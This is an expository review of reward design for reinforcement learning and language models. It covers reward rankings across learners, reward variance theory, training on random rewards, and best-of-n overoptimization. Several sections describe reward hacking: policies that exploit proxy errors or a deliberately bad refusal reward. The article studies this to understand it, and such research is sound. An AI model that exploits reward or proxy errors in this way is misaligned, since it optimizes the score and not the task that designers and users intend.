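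Noise lowers these correlations too. Training involves chance, so even two batches of ten runs with the same learner would rank the rewards somewhat differently. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the correlations between repeated batches for each learner. If both were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25. The paper's appendix does not give R₁ or R₂, so readers cannot correct for noise using the published figures.

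The reruns in the appendix suggest that the noise was considerable. Booth and colleagues checked whether the best reward for one setting beat the top three rewards for another setting, and it did in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involve [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at γ = 0.99. Over 1,000 runs at γ = 0.8, it averaged 53.6 steps without hunger, while the reward that had won there on ten runs averaged 43.8. At γ = 0.5, it did at least as well as the reward that had won there. It was therefore a good choice at all three discount factors, which the ten-run rankings had not shown. At a learning rate of 0.25, however, it averaged only 27 steps, compared with 38 for the winner at that setting.

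The largest difference between the algorithms also shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment. On the first ten runs, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, or about 46 steps without hunger per episode for DDQN and roughly one such step every 47 episodes for A2C. In a rerun of 30 trials, the 90% intervals were 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. The A2C interval includes negative scores, which are impossible, because the method sets the interval's width without using the spread of the results. The midpoints are about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap fell by almost half. A drop like this is normal when researchers select the largest of many noisy differences. The intervals still do not overlap, and the rerun still supports the conclusion that this reward suits DDQN much better than A2C.

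Reward scores based on only a few runs can be misleading. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards that help PPO agents solve puzzles with keys and doors, scoring each candidate on three runs per task. An adaptive search method called CMA-ES produced finalists with scores of 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676. On ten fresh runs per task, their scores dropped to 0.587, 0.596 and 0.497. The three finalists from a random search started lower but rose slightly on the fresh runs, where the best of them scored 0.632, higher than all the CMA-ES finalists. The algorithm and its settings were the same throughout, so the CMA-ES finalists' high initial scores were partly due to lucky runs.

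The choice of rewards and settings may have lowered the correlations further. The 107 rewards came from experts and had all passed the optimum test in an easy layout, which removed many of the bad rewards that every learner would have ranked low. Each algorithm also ran with one fixed configuration. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), comparisons between RL algorithms change with their settings, the environment and the length of training. The A2C results in the table are therefore for the configuration Booth and colleagues used, and another configuration might have learned from the reward that scored 107.

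The designer's objective, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. In this small world, both could learn directly from the sparse objective and did not benefit from the experts' additions. They are also the two most similar algorithms in the table and have the highest correlation.

The experiments show that changing the algorithm or its settings can turn a good reward into a bad one. They come from a single small domain, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, and do not show that reward rankings are generally unrelated across learners.

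### Thirty experts and two different faults

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with RL training or research experience try to solve Hungry Thirsty in an hour. Each participant chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and could train as many agents as time allowed. On average, they tried 4.1 rewards. All the available algorithms could learn from the designer's objective itself, yet 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

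To check for overfitting, the researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward each participant had tried, regardless of the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen. They called the final reward overfit if, with at least one of these algorithms, a discarded reward beat it by more than 20,000 points, equivalent to four steps without hunger per episode. By this test, 15 of 22 participants had overfit their reward. One had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Ignoring signs, the submitted numbers are 50 to 150 times as large. Part of the explanation may be that larger rewards cause larger updates to a neural network at a given learning rate.

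This test favors the hypothesis. With about three discarded rewards and three algorithms, a typical participant's final choice could lose any of nine comparisons. The test also doesn't check whether the chosen reward was better with the participant's own algorithm, which is the first of the two inequalities. A stricter version in the appendix averages each reward's score over the three algorithms before comparing, and finds overfitting in 11 of 24 participants.

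The researchers also found that 53% of the submitted rewards failed the optimum test in at least one layout of the grid. For this test, they used value iteration to compute a policy from the participant's reward and discount factor, then compared its score with that of the optimal policy for the designer's objective. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. On the 4-by-4 grid these distances are three and nine steps, so the chance of getting from the water to the food without becoming thirsty falls from about 73% to 39%. An agent that receives a positive reward just for not being thirsty may then do better by staying at the water.

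One participant ranked the states from best to worst and gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The optimal policy for this reward is to drink forever, even though the ranking seems sensible, because the agent collects 0.3 on every step that it is hungry but not thirsty. Most participants (83%) compared states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

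The two faults need different remedies, as did the +20 and +5 pits on Jueng's grid. If the optimal policy is to drink forever, the designer has to change the reward. An overfit reward may have a good optimum, and changing the algorithm or learning rate may be enough to make it work. Some rewards may have had both faults, since the overfitting count includes rewards that passed only in the easy layout.

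Muslimani and colleagues later reused these rewards. To guard against a lucky match between reward and learner, they scored each reward by its average over three algorithms related to Q-learning, each with 18 combinations of settings and ten runs per combination. Eleven practitioners who had to pick the better of two rewards chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw each reward's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A measure of fidelity that involves no learner could thus predict which reward would work better on average. This suggests that the quality of a reward doesn't depend entirely on its match with one learner, although the three algorithms are closely related and the researchers selected the pairs.

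### Learned rewards that fail to train a new policy

A reward can also become fitted to a single policy. One common way to learn a reward from human preferences is to train a policy and a reward model together. People compare short clips of the policy's behavior, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the updated reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this policy the sampler. They froze the finished reward and used it to train a new policy, the relearner, from scratch. They generated the preferences from a known true reward and also used it to score both policies.

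The first task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. When the samplers trained longer, they performed better, but the relearners performed worse.

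McKinney and colleagues suspect that the choice of clips is responsible. A well-trained sampler mostly produces good running, so nearly all the comparisons are between good clips. The reward model then learns little about how to get from falling over to running, which a new policy has to learn first. The sampler and relearner used the same algorithm and settings. They differed mainly in their initial policy and in the rewards they had seen, because the sampler's reward changed during training. Judging the reward by the sampler's performance would have favored the largest budget, which produced the worst reward for training a new policy from scratch.

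In their second task, a 20-by-20 grid has an inside and an outside room, and the agent should stay inside. The samplers rarely went outside, so the reward model had little data there and sometimes mistakenly assigned high rewards to outside cells. The researchers computed a nearly optimal policy directly from the reward and used it as the relearner, so when it did badly, the cause was the reward's optimum and not poor learning. The error had not affected the sampler because it never went near those cells. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one model or five, so the improvement could not be seen from their behavior.

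In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, however, training the sampler for longer did not make the relearners perform worse, even though it moved the learned reward further from the true one, as measured by EPIC distance. McKinney and colleagues note that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that larger tasks could involve a different mechanism.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have changed the algorithm while keeping hand-written rewards fixed. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), non-experts wrote 12 rewards, revising them after watching videos of the policies they had trained. HEPO, an algorithm designed to cope with flawed rewards, got better results from these rewards than PPO, which did poorly with several of them. A designer who used only PPO might have thrown out rewards that were good enough for HEPO.

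Language models now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes rewards as code, trains a policy on each and revises the code based on the results. In one round of one such method, Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot that has to press a button. PPO agents trained on each reward for a million steps, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and revised it for the next round. Each round therefore selects for rewards that suit PPO with a million training steps, much as the experts' edits did. The paper also tests 30 features of such methods across nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. This is evidence that design tricks often fail to carry over to other tasks and methods, but it doesn't show how well the finished rewards would work with a different learner.

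Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, on a deliberately bad reward for models that answer questions about images. The reward gives +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, so the optimal policy always refuses. A larger model judged how often the trained models' answers amounted to reward hacking. Across the model sizes tested, the rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it was 67.2% for a model with 2 billion parameters but 45.5% for one with 8 billion, the lowest rate of the three algorithms. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards when it compares answers within a group, while RLOO passes them on with little change. The optimal policy was the same for all three algorithms, but they differed in how far training moved the model toward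 it.

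## Why the same reward teaches one language model and not another

Language models usually undergo reinforcement learning (RL) late in training, after they have learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents and often to imitate good answers. A model therefore starts RL with strong tendencies to produce certain outputs. These tendencies make up its initial policy, which is part of the learner. Two models can train on the same reward with the same algorithm, settings and budget and still get very different results because their initial policies produce different outputs.

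### Probability times advantage

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the effect of a reward is easier to see if each complete output counts as a single choice. Suppose the model has a number θ_y, called a logit, for each possible output y to a prompt. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_z)

The sum runs over all possible outputs z. The policy's average reward is V = Σ π(y) r(y). Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, GRPO and RLOO, change the logits in the direction that raises V fastest. With very small steps, each logit moves at the rate

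dθ_y/dt = π(y) [ r(y) − V ]

The term in brackets is the output's advantage, or how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average reward. Because the advantage is multiplied by π(y), an output that the model rarely produces is reinforced only weakly, even if its reward is high.

Suppose that a and b are equally good answers to a prompt and that all other answers are worthless. Reward 1 gives 1 for a and 0 for any other answer, and reward 2 gives 1 for b and 0 for any other answer. Each reward wrongly gives 0 to one good answer, so they have equal fidelity. Both also pass the optimum test, because always answering a is as good as always answering b. Now suppose a model answers a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.00001.

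| | Average reward at the start | Advantage of the paid answer | First push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 (pays for a) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Reward 2 (pays for b) | 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |

The first push is about 9,000 times larger with reward 1. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many answers, the equation implies that a reaches a probability of 50% after about 13 units of training time with reward 1, while b needs about 100,000 units to reach 50% with reward 2. Real training estimates the gradient from sampled answers, and this model would produce b only about once in 100,000 attempts. For a second model with the two probabilities swapped, reward 2 is better by the same margin.

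### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this observation into a general result. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to human preferences and then train a language model on it, usually with a penalty for moving far from the initial policy. Developers mostly judge reward models by their accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy is a measure of fidelity, and it ignores how far apart the rewards are. Reward variance measures that distance for the outputs a given policy is likely to produce:

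Var(r, π) = E[ (r(y) − V)² ], with y drawn from π

In the example, the variance is 0.09 for reward 1 and 0.00001 for reward 2. These values equal the first pushes. Swapping the model's probabilities also swaps the variances.

The first theorem concerns the time t_γ that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by an amount γ. It holds whether the designer measures the rise with the true reward, the proxy or any other reward:

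t_γ ≥ c · (average variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

The factor c depends on γ, on the strength of the penalty, on the maximum output length and on the network. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The actual time can be much longer than this minimum, and in the example it grows roughly in proportion to 1/variance. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient and its higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

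The second theorem shows that accuracy does not prevent this. For any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward makes t_γ arbitrarily long, because it ranks every output correctly but gives nearly the same reward to all the likely ones. There is also a reward with an accuracy of at most 2/|𝒴|, where |𝒴| is the number of possible outputs, for which t_γ is at most of order 1/π(y^γ). This reward ranks almost every pair of outputs incorrectly, but it scores one sufficiently good output, y^γ, far higher than any other.

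The third theorem is the one that bears most directly on the choice of learner. It states that there are two rewards, r and r′, and two families of initial policies, Π and Π′, such that

- for policies in Π, t_γ is bounded with r and arbitrarily long with r′;
- for policies in Π′, t_γ is bounded with r′ and arbitrarily long with r.

The proof uses rewards like those in the example. Each gives credit for a different good output, and the policies in each family almost never produce the output that the other family's reward credits. All the policies start with the same average true reward, so the reversal does not come from one family being more capable.

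The second and third theorems assume a separate logit for every output, and all three assume exact gradients and tiny steps. A real network shares its parameters across outputs, so learning one answer can make a similar answer more likely.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained five proxy rewards on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training comparisons came from Pythia's own outputs. A sixth reward was the true reward with the gaps between output scores compressed, which left the ranking of outputs unchanged. They put all the rewards on a common scale to make their variances comparable, and trained Pythia on each for six passes through the prompts.

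| Reward | Variance for Pythia | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

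Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. After one pass, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.834, compared with −0.283 for accuracy on Pythia's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.940.

These correlations come from only six rewards, and the negative one depends heavily on the compressed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate but have low variance. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on Pythia's outputs give the same ranking, so those five alone could not show which of the two matters. The experiment shows that an accurate reward can train a model slowly, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with the reward models developers use.

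For the first couple of passes, Pythia also improved faster when trained on one of the proxies than when trained on the true reward. Sorg's tuned rewards similarly outperformed the designer's objective with weak planners. Pythia lost this advantage with longer training, as the true reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and could start to fall once the model learned to exploit the proxy's errors.

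A second experiment used four publicly available reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward models scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy that doesn't involve the language model to be trained. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward varied from one language model to another. High variance was not enough either, because the reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every language model. Training on it increased its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to improve as much.

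Variance matters because of how policy gradient methods use a reward. Best-of-n selection, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged, generates n outputs, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking of the outputs matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for this method. Selecting by the compressed reward, which trained Pythia so slowly, would give the same outputs as selecting by the true one.

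### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

Another weakness of accuracy is that it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training and find that some do no harm and others help. In their analysis, each output has a feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the product of this vector and the policy's parameters. An output's logit still moves by the output's probability times its advantage, but it also moves when the policy learns about other outputs with similar features.

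A reward error is usually benign if it puts an output's reward below the initial policy's average. The output then has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely whether its reward is slightly or far too low. This does harm only if the output was one of the best.

Errors on outputs that the initial policy hardly ever produces are benign too, at least for a while. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set Z of outputs, by at most Δ, and that no feature vector is longer than B. Shang and colleagues prove that training on either reward for a time T gives policies within ε of each other if

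π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

Here π₀(Z) is the initial probability of producing any output in Z, and ε is a limit on the difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an initial probability of up to about 9 in 10 million at T = 1, but only about 4 in 100 billion at T = 2, so the guarantee covers only short runs. It is also very conservative, since in the earlier example an output with a probability of 0.00001 took about 100,000 units of time to become common.

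The obvious harmful error is a high reward for a bad output, which invites reward hacking. A moderate reward for a bad output can also do harm if the model is likely to produce it, because training may stall there. For the same reason, an error that lowers the reward for such an output can help. In one simulation, the true reward gave 1 to the best output, 0.8 to a mediocre one and −1 to all the others. Suppose the initial policy gives the best output a probability of 0.001 and the mediocre one 0.1. The average reward is then about −0.82. The first push on each output is its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average), which is 0.162 for the mediocre output and 0.0018 for the best, a ratio of about 89. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, the average rises toward 0.8. The best output's advantage falls from 1.8 to 0.2 and its probability also falls, so the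 push on it becomes very small. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 prevents this, because only the best output then has a positive advantage.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output, y*, is rare enough. Escaping from the mediocre output takes at least order π₀(y*)^(−14/13) time, while training on the proxy that skips it takes at most order 1/π₀(y*). The ratio between these bounds grows slowly as y* becomes rarer and, ignoring constants, is only about 2.4 when π₀(y*) is 0.00001. The theorem therefore guarantees a long absolute delay but not a large relative one.

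The error helps only a learner that is more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. The effect also depends on whether the two outputs have similar features. If they do, learning the mediocre output can bring the policy closer to the best one, but if their features conflict, the policy may never reach the best output.

Whether partial credit helps or hinders a learner depends partly on what the learner already does. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions in the same answer. One such instruction was to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach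 it both. When it followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. But in some cases with a large initial difference, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. Rewarding an intermediate step also helped the box-opening agents of Singh and colleagues.

The researchers also used the theory to improve the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the outputs that should have ranked lower receive less than the language model's average reward. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure better predicted the gain in true reward. The harm-aware version usually did better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to errors on improbable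 outputs did not consistently help, although such errors hardly matter according to the theory. Accounting for the initial policy in this way therefore explains only a small part of the differences between reward models.

### Rewards decided by a coin flip

A reward's effect depends most on the initial policy when the reward has no fidelity at all. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on math problems with a reward of 1 or 0 assigned at random. This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Its score rose by 29.1 points when the reward was for correct answers and by 24.1 points when it was for matching answers known to be wrong. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little from random rewards or got worse, so a rise in Qwen's score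 is not enough to show that a reward is good.

The equation for the logits predicts no learning here. A coin-flip reward has the same average for every output, so no output has an advantage, and a policy that followed the exact gradient would not change. The gains must come from something the theory leaves out, such as random variation between samples or the details of the algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With random rewards, a correct answer is as likely to lose probability as to gain it.

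### Habits, memorized answers or strength

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, GRPO ignores rewards that would raise it further but still applies those that lower it. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit never applies to it. Clipping may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

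One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code while solving a problem, although the model cannot run it. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, roughly half the actual gain. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes code in 98% of its answers, but it is right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without, so strengthening the habit would not help it. The other Llama and OLMo2 models the researchers checked wrote no code.

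Qwen benefited from the habit even without training. When Shao and colleagues made it begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object on similar grounds to claims that RL improves reasoning, arguing that RL should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

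Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data already included the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On the more recent LiveMathBench, Qwen completed no problems word for word. They also found that much of the gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format used in training, since the model already scored much higher without that format before the training.

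They then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. This supports the contamination explanation, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in being long calculations with decimal answers, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help much with them. Shao and colleagues also tested Qwen on AIME 2025, a contest held after the models' training data ended. The rewards other than the correct one changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, much less than on MATH-500.

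Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that as Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, it became more confident of the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both. The researchers traced the change to a few middle layers of Qwen's network and could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting particular neurons there. A weakness of their method is that they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any question it had really learned to solve.

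Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as the cause and point instead to the strength of the model relative to the problems. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen's tokens, and scores often rose with clipping off and sometimes fell with it on. Shao and colleagues had found no robust gain without clipping, although individual runs varied a lot. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than it seems, because with random rewards the larger part averages out to zero, while the small correction can add up if its direction stays constant.

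Their explanation considers a group of G answers, of which n are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards misassign advantage, and the expected loss is also n(G − n)/G. For a group of 16, this is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so the expected loss is smaller for a strong model, and its scores fluctuate less. But because the expected loss equals the full advantage for any n, the correct answers have no advantage left on average. The calculation explains why random rewards do less damage to a strong model, but not why they would improve it.

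Chen and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, improved with random rewards about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, though it may also have seen the test, MATH-500, in training. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, while the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B made steady early gains. These results show that the effect is not limited to Qwen2.5-Math and suggest that having seen the test is not enough to produce it. They don't rule out contamination for the distilled Llama, because Chen and colleagues report signs that both its base model and its teacher had seen MATH-500.

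### Two checkpoints of the same model

In all these comparisons between model families, the models produced different outputs during training, so they had different material to learn from. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed this difference. They took two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of its general pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of a more selective mixture that included task-focused data. Each checkpoint produced a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with the same answers and rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs of 500 updates.

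| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Initial score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, however, nearly all of that average gain came from one of 16 runs, which gained 66.5 points to reach 80%. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than the earlier checkpoint did. The comparison is more convincing with the later checkpoint's answers, where its average gain would still be nearly 12 points without the best run. The two checkpoints therefore gain different amounts even when they see the same outputs and rewards. Chen and colleagues' calculation cannot explain this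 difference, because both checkpoints saw the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward. Memorized test answers are also an unlikely cause, since the researchers generated the problems themselves.

Mao and colleagues suggest that training can bring out abilities a model has but does not yet use reliably. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a later checkpoint on random rewards. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, the checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics to learn from, so the model may only have learned to present answers more reliably, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. The effect of random rewards also varied widely across 12 checkpoints from the later stage of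 training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2 gained an average of 0.4 points from a reward for correct answers. After 3,896 billion tokens, the same reward, algorithm and number of updates produced an average gain of 79.5 points. A model's score before training with the reward poorly predicted how much it would gain. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the correct reward. The score measures how often a model is right on average, but not how its correct answers are spread across problems, so it does not determine the reward variance on each problem. A designer who had only the checkpoint that reached 8.5% might have concluded that a reward for correct answers does not work.

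## When stronger optimization turns a useful reward into an exploited one

Most of the failing learners discussed so far learned too little from their reward, but a learner can also fail by optimizing its reward too strongly. Optimizer strength is how far a learner can raise its reward, whether by searching through more outputs, training longer, using a larger network or controlling its actions more finely. If a proxy reward contains errors, a stronger optimizer may find behavior that scores well only because of those errors.

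### Picking the best of n outputs

The simplest case is best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs. Its strength as an optimizer depends only on n. Suppose a policy produces three kinds of output.

| Output | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Good | 0.299 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploiting | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0 |

The proxy is exactly right about 99.9% of what this policy produces. Selection keeps an ordinary output only if all n outputs are ordinary, which has probability 0.7ⁿ. It keeps a good output if at least one is good and none is exploiting, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ. In all other cases it keeps an exploiting output, which is worth nothing. The expected true reward is therefore

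V(n) = 0.6 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8 × (0.999ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ) = 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ − 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ

This is 0.659 at n = 1 and peaks at 0.788 at n = 13. From n = 194 on, it is below its starting value, and at n = 1,000 it is 0.294. The expected proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.660 at n = 1 to 0.801 at n = 13 and 0.926 at n = 1,000.

Going from n draws to n + 1 changes V by 0.06 × 0.7ⁿ − 0.0008 × 0.999ⁿ. The gain comes from replacing an ordinary output with a good one, and it shrinks by 30% with every draw because the selector is increasingly likely to have a good output already. The loss comes from the risk of drawing an exploiting output, and it shrinks by only 0.1% per draw. The gain is about 53 times the loss at the second draw, but the loss is larger from the fourteenth draw on.

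In the next table, the rewards stay fixed and only the policy changes. Ordinary outputs have a probability of 0.7 in each row, and good outputs make up the rest.

| Probability of an exploiting output | V(1) | V(13) | V(100) | V(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.660 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.001 | 0.659 | 0.788 | 0.724 | 0.294 |
| 0.1 | 0.580 | 0.201 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true reward falls from the second draw on. The optimum test rejects this reward because an exploiting output maximizes it. But a designer who draws 13 outputs from the policy in the middle row gets almost the full 0.8 that a good output is worth.

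Errors in the middle of the proxy's range can instead make the true reward fall and then recover as n grows. Suppose 79.9% of outputs are ordinary and worth 0.6, 20% get a higher proxy reward but are worthless, and 0.1% get the highest proxy reward and are worth 1. The expected true reward then falls from 0.480 at n = 1 to 0.074 at n = 10, but recovers to 0.632 at n = 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that Khalaf and colleagues had identified all four patterns in 2025: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall and then a rise. Errors that leave the ranking intact, such as adding the same constant to every true reward, do no harm under best-of-n selection.

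### From a scaling law to the top of the ranking

The rise and fall became well known through Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as the true, or "gold", reward and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They measured the gold reward against the KL divergence, a measure of how far optimization has moved the outputs away from the initial policy. With d as the square root of this divergence, they fitted the gold reward under best-of-n selection with d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). α and β varied regularly with the proxy's size. The number of comparisons used to train the proxy also mattered, but Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. The newer paper examines how much gain a given number of comparisons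 can support, whatever method turns them into a reward.

Fitting one curve assumes that the true reward will follow one pattern. More recent work on best-of-n selection starts from the joint distribution of proxy and true rewards and derives the pattern from it. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), each output has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of outputs with a lower proxy reward, and Q(u) is the average true reward of outputs at that rank. The highest of n random ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so

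V(n) = ∫ Q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

In the three-output example, Q is 0.6 up to u = 0.7, then 0.8 up to u = 0.999, and 0 above that, which gives the same V(n) as before. As n grows, the integral depends increasingly on roughly the top 1/n of the ranking, so overall accuracy is a poor predictor of V(n) when n is large.

The formula also lets a designer who can find the true reward of every output in one pool estimate V(n) for any n up to the pool's size, without repeating the selection. But this estimate can miss rare exploits. About 90% of pools of 100 outputs from the example policy contain no exploiting output, and an estimate from such a pool would show only improvement.

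*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares how many right and wrong answers get very high proxy rewards. Wrong answers can dominate the top of the ranking even if they score lower on average. Suppose half of all answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. About 15.9% of correct answers and 9.1% of wrong ones score above 2. But only 0.13% of correct answers score above 4, compared with 0.38% of wrong ones, so nearly three quarters of the answers above 4 are wrong. The paper derives a warning signal for excessive sampling that can be computed from the proxy scores alone, though it is meant for rewards whose scores separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

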